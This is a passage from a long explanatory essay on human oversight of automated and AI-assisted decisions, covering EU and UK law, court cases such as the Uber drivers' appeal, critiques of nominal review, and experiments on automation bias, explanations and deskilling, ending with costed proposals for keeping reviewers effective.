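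In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among member states later dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*.

### Complaints about moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest online platforms to let users complain about removed posts and suspended accounts. Platforms must decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff, and not solely on the basis of automated means" (Article 20(6)).

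A platform's employees could supervise decisions without reading each complaint, for example by approving batches of replies drafted by software. Users would find this hard to detect, because an automated message like the one Camille Hanson received from Meta doesn't show whether a person made the decision behind it.

The act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. The largest must also publish how many people work on moderation in each official EU language. No platform has to report how many complaints a person read, which would be the most useful figure.

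### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, companies have been allowed to automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

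These safeguards apply when a decision has "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The act sets no minimum review time per case and no share of errors that a reviewer must catch, but ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

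One advantage of the British approach is that companies can automate routine decisions openly, so they have less need to employ someone to click "approve". But a company that can pass off its human reviews as meaningful still avoids the safeguards, so companies still have some incentive to employ token reviewers.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem under the GDPR, where even a human who is involved only in name can take a system outside the protections for automated decisions. They use "humanwashing" to mean making a system sound safe by mentioning a human in the loop, without evidence that the human has any effect. They recommend asking what the person changes and how anyone knows.

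### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains the most detailed of these rules. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Developers must design them so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
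- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

These two articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs. But a company could still formally comply with a stop button, a training course and a named overseer who has thirty seconds per case. Neither article specifies how many errors the overseer should catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. In Skitka's experiment, explaining the errors to participants beforehand reduced one kind but not the other.

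Neither article applies yet. The oversight duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but technical standards were late, and the EU postponed the duties a few days before the deadline. The dates below come from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* and a summary by the law firm Cooley.

| Duty under the AI Act | Start date |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | February 2, 2025, with two more bans from December 2, 2026 |
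| Helping staff to understand AI | February 2, 2025, in a weaker form since July 27, 2026 |
| Rules for general-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot | August 2, 2026 |
| Human oversight in areas such as hiring, credit and policing | December 2, 2027 |
| Human oversight of AI in products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| High-risk duties for public authorities' older systems | August 2, 2030 |

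As of December 2026, the AI Act doesn't yet require anyone to oversee a high-risk system. Employers do have to help staff understand AI, but they no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

Private companies can also avoid the oversight duties after 2027, because a high-risk system already in use on the start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. A company could apparently install hiring software in November 2027 and later halve the number of people reviewing its recommendations without losing the exemption, because cutting staff doesn't change the software's design. Ordinary content moderation and coding assistants aren't on the high-risk list, so Article 14 would not stop the shift from aid to replacement at a company like Ruth's.

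### Courts and regulators against symbolic review

Courts have already used the GDPR against companies whose human oversight was only nominal. In April 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled on the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found their role little more than symbolic, partly because Uber hadn't shown how well qualified they were. It ordered the company to explain the decisions to the drivers.

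In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €5 million, partly over automated decisions about its riders. In October 2025 the European Commission said in a preliminary finding that appeals on Facebook and Instagram didn't appear to let users explain themselves or send evidence. The finding didn't settle whether people were deciding the appeals.

The Uber case shows that a court can recognise when human review is only symbolic and put the burden on the company to show that the review was real. But relying on lawsuits has a weakness, because the drivers had already lost their accounts.

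### Green's argument against oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks the problem is more fundamental than weak enforcement. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful".

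Green found two flaws in these policies. First, people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and explanations of the algorithm's reasoning don't reliably help. Second, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because lawmakers who wrongly believe that a person will catch the mistakes let agencies adopt algorithms that they would otherwise reject. When such an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to be in charge.

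One of Green's examples is from Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for a theft he hadn't committed, after face-recognition software wrongly matched his photograph to a shop's security video. The match came with a warning that it was only a lead, not grounds for arrest. The police chief later blamed sloppy detective work, and the detectives had done too little to check the match. But the warning had also let the department use unreliable software while leaving its officers to deal with the errors.

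The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) supports much of this. The EDPS, or European Data Protection Supervisor, monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its paper lists common assumptions about oversight that often turn out to be false, with a case for each:

- **Overseers have a usable way to override the system.** Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.
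- **Overseers want to prevent harm.** Staff were supposed to check the debt notices produced by Robodebt, an Australian system that looked for overpaid welfare benefits. Managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review.
- **A decision isn't automated if a person makes the final choice.** Police in Durham, England, used a program that estimated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about each suspect but often followed the program.

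The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Giving such reviewers more time or a better interface might not make their decisions fairer.

Green's first claim is too strong if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm well. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people and AI together identified birds better than either did alone. Oversight also sometimes fails for reasons an employer can fix. Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" (Hindi 2025, in *Green*). But the second flaw exists whenever the law assumes that oversight works and nobody checks, even if good oversight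 is possible.

### Making the institution prove it

Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight", which has two stages. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. If it planned to rely on human reviewers, it would also need evidence that people can do the kind of review it plans. The public would then examine the agency's justification and any such evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

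Under most current rules, an agency can appoint a reviewer and wait for someone to show that the arrangement fails. Green's main change would be to make the agency show beforehand that it works, much as a manufacturer must show that two pilots can fly a new airliner. Swedish researchers similarly tested breast screening with AI on real patients before hospitals adopted it.

Such tests cost money and take time, and a small town council could hardly run its own trial. Green's standard could also keep a bad human process in place while an agency gathers evidence about a better automated one, unless the existing process has to pass the same test. Approval before adoption is also weak evidence of how well oversight will work in the fifth year, when the reviewers may have twice the caseload. The proposal would work best if agencies repeated the tests and shared their evidence with others using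 the same system.

### The moral crumple zone

A nominal overseer is convenient to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The nearest human takes the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the pilots of Air France 447, whose mistakes drew attention away from the design of the automation.

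In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, had been watching a television show on her phone. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. American investigators criticised the driver's inattention and Uber's failure to guard against it. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

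The driver did something wrong, but she bore all the criminal consequences even though the company had designed a job in which inattention was predictable.

The GDPR and the AI Act place their duties on organisations and not on individual reviewers, which should help, but an employer can still discipline the reviewer whose name is on a bad decision. The EDPS recommends that when a controller misses a critical alert, investigators instead ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could handle and why the procedures didn't help.

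### What an imperfect rule can still do

Oversight laws can be useful even when reviewers miss most mistakes. They give companies a reason to keep funding reviewers, because a manager who wants to dismiss them all has to explain how the company will comply. They also create records that can later show a review was a sham, as internal figures did at Cigna. The AI Act will require organisations to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. The laws also give people a ground for appeal. Without Article 22, OQ would have had a much weaker case, and Uber might have ended the dispute by pointing to its review team.

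Each benefit has limits. The budget may pay for people who approve decisions without reviewing them, and a record of approvals can make a bad process look careful. Appeals are slow. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later.

Green could also reply that the law might require staffing figures, records and appeals directly, without treating the reviewer as a safeguard. Britain's act partly does this. The reply is strong for government agencies, because legislators can bar them from using an algorithm until it has passed a test. For private companies, the likely alternative to a weak oversight rule is often no rule, which would leave people like the Uber drivers worse off.

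### A demonstrated ability to override

The World Economic Forum article, published in July 2026, proposes a stricter rule that would require reviewers to have "a demonstrated ability to override the system," not just to be present, and employers to give them regular practice without the AI. The author argues that a law guaranteeing reviewers the chance to intervene can't ensure that they will know when to do it.

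If such a rule were carelessly worded, a company could meet it by showing an inspector that the override button works. A better version would require the company to show that reviewers with their normal caseload know when to press the button, for example by planting known errors. Regulators would have to set the share of errors reviewers must catch according to the harm an error could do, and repeat the test as the software and staff change. The EDPS paper includes a related proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that organisations publish the results of tests of their human oversight.

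Lawmakers would also have to decide what happens when reviewers fail. The EDPS suggests that if people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is deciding by itself. Under a law based on that presumption, a lender whose staff failed the test could keep using its software, but it would have to tell applicants that a machine had made the decision and give them the rights that apply to automated decisions.

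## Methods for keeping reviewers alert, skilled and independent

An employer whose reviewers miss too many planted errors can change what they see, how they practise or how it organises their work. Researchers have tested some of these remedies and found that a few popular ones did badly, but they have done the least testing on the commitments that would demand the most from an organisation.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

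People who see a machine's answer first tend to start from it. A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts this and makes them think when they decide. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements but misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing them.

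| Picked the right ingredient to replace | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing steps cut the share of wrong AI suggestions that people followed from 64 to 48 percent. But people with no AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong, and the forcing steps didn't significantly improve the overall score. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people facing a forcing step were right on about 67 percent of meals, compared with 72 percent for people who saw its answer immediately, which would cancel most of the gain. The method therefore makes most sense where following a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one.

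Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and they tended to handle the AI's mistakes better when using designs they liked and trusted less. If a company lets reviewers choose their favourite software, they may therefore pick the software that makes them least careful. The forcing designs helped more among people who enjoy hard thinking.

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the three steps, so their experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting. The newer heart-sound experiment is discouraging because physicians who committed to a diagnosis first still gave up correct answers.

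Recording the first answer is still useful because it lets an employer see how often reviewers abandon a correct one. The employer could also send disagreements to a second person instead of letting the first reviewer give in. *DOCUEVAL* (2025) describes document-evaluation software that makes reviewers finish their own assessment before showing it beside the AI's, with the differences highlighted. Because a person does the whole evaluation every time, most companies could afford this only for a sample of cases or for the most serious ones.

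### Explanations that increase agreement

By 2021, researchers had found that explanations of a machine's answer could make people more likely to accept it whether or not it was correct, according to Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. Providing explanations still seems like less work, since the reviewer only has to check the reasoning, and language models have since made it easy to attach a fluent explanation to any recommendation.

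In 2024 a team led from Harvard Business School tested such explanations with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures. The 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries in a health competition. They worked without AI, with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry than those without it. On subjective criteria, they followed the AI 12 points more often when it gave a rationale. Rationales made no such difference on factual criteria, and experts were as easily swayed as the other evaluators.

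Despite the extra agreement, rationales didn't improve the quality of decisions compared with bare recommendations, according to *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a later paper on the experiment that covers 3,002 decisions. There were also signs that rationales led people to reject more unconventional entries with high potential. In that paper, people did better with either kind of AI help than they did alone. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), citing a later version of the paper, reports that only bare recommendations improved on people working alone, and suggests withholding rationales when people screen ideas.

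Lane and colleagues explain that a language model generates its rationale the same way it generates its recommendation, from patterns in its training data. The rationale is therefore not a record of how the model reached the recommendation, and a convincing one is weak evidence that the recommendation is right. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the size of the effect may have changed. Newer models make better recommendations, but they can also write more persuasive defences of bad ones.

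Explanations may help people judge their own uncertainty. In a study reported by Digital Health Insights, explanations didn't make physicians significantly more accurate, but the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better. That is useful if an unsure physician can ask a colleague.

Some reviewers avoid explanations of AI advice. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which people acting as lending officers reviewed $10,000 loan requests. Many chose not to find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, though the explanation could have revealed that race or gender had influenced the rating. They avoided explanations most when their bonuses depended on repayment.

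Evidence that a reviewer can check is probably more useful than an argument. *DOCUEVAL* links to the relevant rule and attaches excerpts from the document, which a reviewer can compare with the original. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes systems that give evidence for and against an answer but make no recommendation. It warns that these systems take more effort to use and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

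### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI might weaken experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 that the same 19 doctors later did without its help. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent in the later ones.

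The fall could have been anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. No clinic went without AI for comparison, so the season or some other change might explain part of the fall. The later patients were younger, which makes adenomas less likely, but more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the effect. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

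A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 percent after they stopped. Less experienced doctors found more while using AI, and their rate afterwards was not significantly different from before.

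The Norwegian result is only partly reassuring. The range of uncertainty includes a fall of about five points among the experienced doctors. Those doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off. This suggests that the Polish doctors' habits changed more than their skills. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to point something out. They had an average of 27.6 years' experience and, after the AI arrived, still did nearly half of the counted examinations without it, so they seem unlikely to have run short of practice in three months.

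*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study. AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI later did better on quality measures, though the study included only six doctors.

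If the Polish result is right, regular unaided work doesn't guarantee that people keep their skills, but it lets an employer measure how well they perform without the aid, which is a strong reason to schedule it. Unaided practice on patients can do harm, however. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points, though later studies of ordinary practice found less benefit. Doctors could practise on recorded examinations instead, and moderators on old posts.

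### Making oversight tolerable work

Reviewers also need work they find tolerable. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people with grading experience had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had marked, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading every answer themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some said they felt useless. The participants later preferred to concentrate on cases where a mistake would matter, such as students who had narrowly failed. Two of the four groups designed a screen with no accept-or-reject decision for each answer, so that reviewers wouldn't slip back into grading.

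A follow-up study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), examined oversight as part of an ordinary job. For three months, the researchers studied eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between 159 statistics students and a chatbot. The tutors called the work boring and tiring, and one said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Above all, they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. The researchers used the comments to adjust the chatbot only once, in the ninth week.

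At the same time, the researchers gave the tutors a better screen, which let them choose which conversations to review, share interesting ones with each other and receive feedback on their comments. All but one then rated their sense of mastery higher, and the other's rating stayed the same. But they still doubted that their reviews mattered, and they contradicted one another because nobody had decided how much help the chatbot should give. Reviewers can use a better screen to see where they disagree, but someone in charge has to decide what counts as a mistake.

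Both studies were small and looked at how people experienced the work, and neither shows that happier reviewers catch more errors. Still, writing down the standard and telling reviewers what happened to their corrections takes little effort. Ruth's employer could send her a weekly list of the posts she had tried to save and what happened to each one.

### Five commitments and their cost

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforcing breaks, rotating people between tasks, and barring people from deciding on approvals that benefit them. They also want employers to drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. These proposals are sensible, but a manager with a backlog can quickly suspend most of them. Five stronger commitments would limit what that manager can do.

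Suppose a platform wants to cut its 50 reviewers to 20. Each costs $60,000 a year, or $30 an hour, so the cut would save $1.8 million a year. The figures below are invented, but they show roughly how the costs compare.

| Commitment | What it involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A staffing floor | Never fewer than 20 reviewers | $1.2 million a year |
| A threshold the software must meet before review is cut | 3,000 rechecked decisions at five minutes each | $7,500 per test |
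| Approval by someone whose budget doesn't benefit from the cut | Half of an auditor's time | $75,000 a year, plus $150,000 in lost savings for each month of delay |
| A budget for unaided work | A tenth of the 20 reviewers' time | $120,000 a year |
| A tested plan for bringing people back | Two practice days a year, and $5,000 retainers for ten former reviewers | About $60,000 a year |

The four methods other than the floor cost about $260,000 in a year with one test, or 15 percent of the saving, not counting any delay.

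**The staffing floor** has the longest track record, because of the two-pilot rule. It works less well where the workload can grow. If the number of posts doubles, the same 20 people have half as long for each. A manager who is rewarded for speed can let that happen without breaking the rule. A minimum time per post would prevent it, but the manager could then have the software send fewer posts to people. The platform would have to set both the minimum time per post and the share of posts that people see. A floor can also stay in place after it is no longer needed, as happened with the third crew member on United's 737s, so it needs a way to end.

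**A threshold set in advance** defines failure before the results are known. The Swedish breast-screening researchers decided before their trial how many additional interval cancers would count as failure. Managers in a hurry may choose an average that hides the worst errors, or repeat the test until the software passes. If an unfit system has a 5 percent chance of passing one test, it has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. Publishing the threshold and every attempt would make both practices harder. The platform should also state beforehand which results would restore human review.

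**Outside approval** is normal in aviation, where a manufacturer can't certify its own minimum crew. The 737 MAX shows that outside approval can fail if the company hides what the approver needs to know. An auditor inside a company needs direct access to the rechecked decisions, not a summary from the team that wants to cut staff, and the auditor's pay and promotion can't depend on that team. If executives treat every refusal as a delay, the auditor may start approving everything, as a tired reviewer does.

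**Unaided work** already happens in some cockpits, though its benefits there are unproven. It is easy to cancel in a busy week because people finish fewer cases without the machine. The platform could count unaided hours as completed work and pay for them from a budget the queue manager can't spend on anything else. The platform should also score the results, given what happened in Poland.

**A tested plan for bringing people back** seems to be the least tried of the five. YouTube restored some human review in 2020, only months after sending its reviewers home, but a platform that had dismissed its reviewers would have to find and retrain people while its software was failing. If the software handles 100,000 posts a day and a careful reviewer can handle 200, the 20 remaining reviewers could cover only 4 percent of the posts. Ten returning colleagues would raise that to 6 percent. The plan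 therefore has to specify which posts people would review first and whether the rest would stay up. The platform could test the plan by switching off the software for one queue without warning. A manager with a speed target will want to run the test on a quiet day, so someone else should choose the date.

The platform could also change what it rewards. For example, it could tie part of the manager's bonus to the share of seeded errors the team catches, as long as someone outside the team plants the errors.
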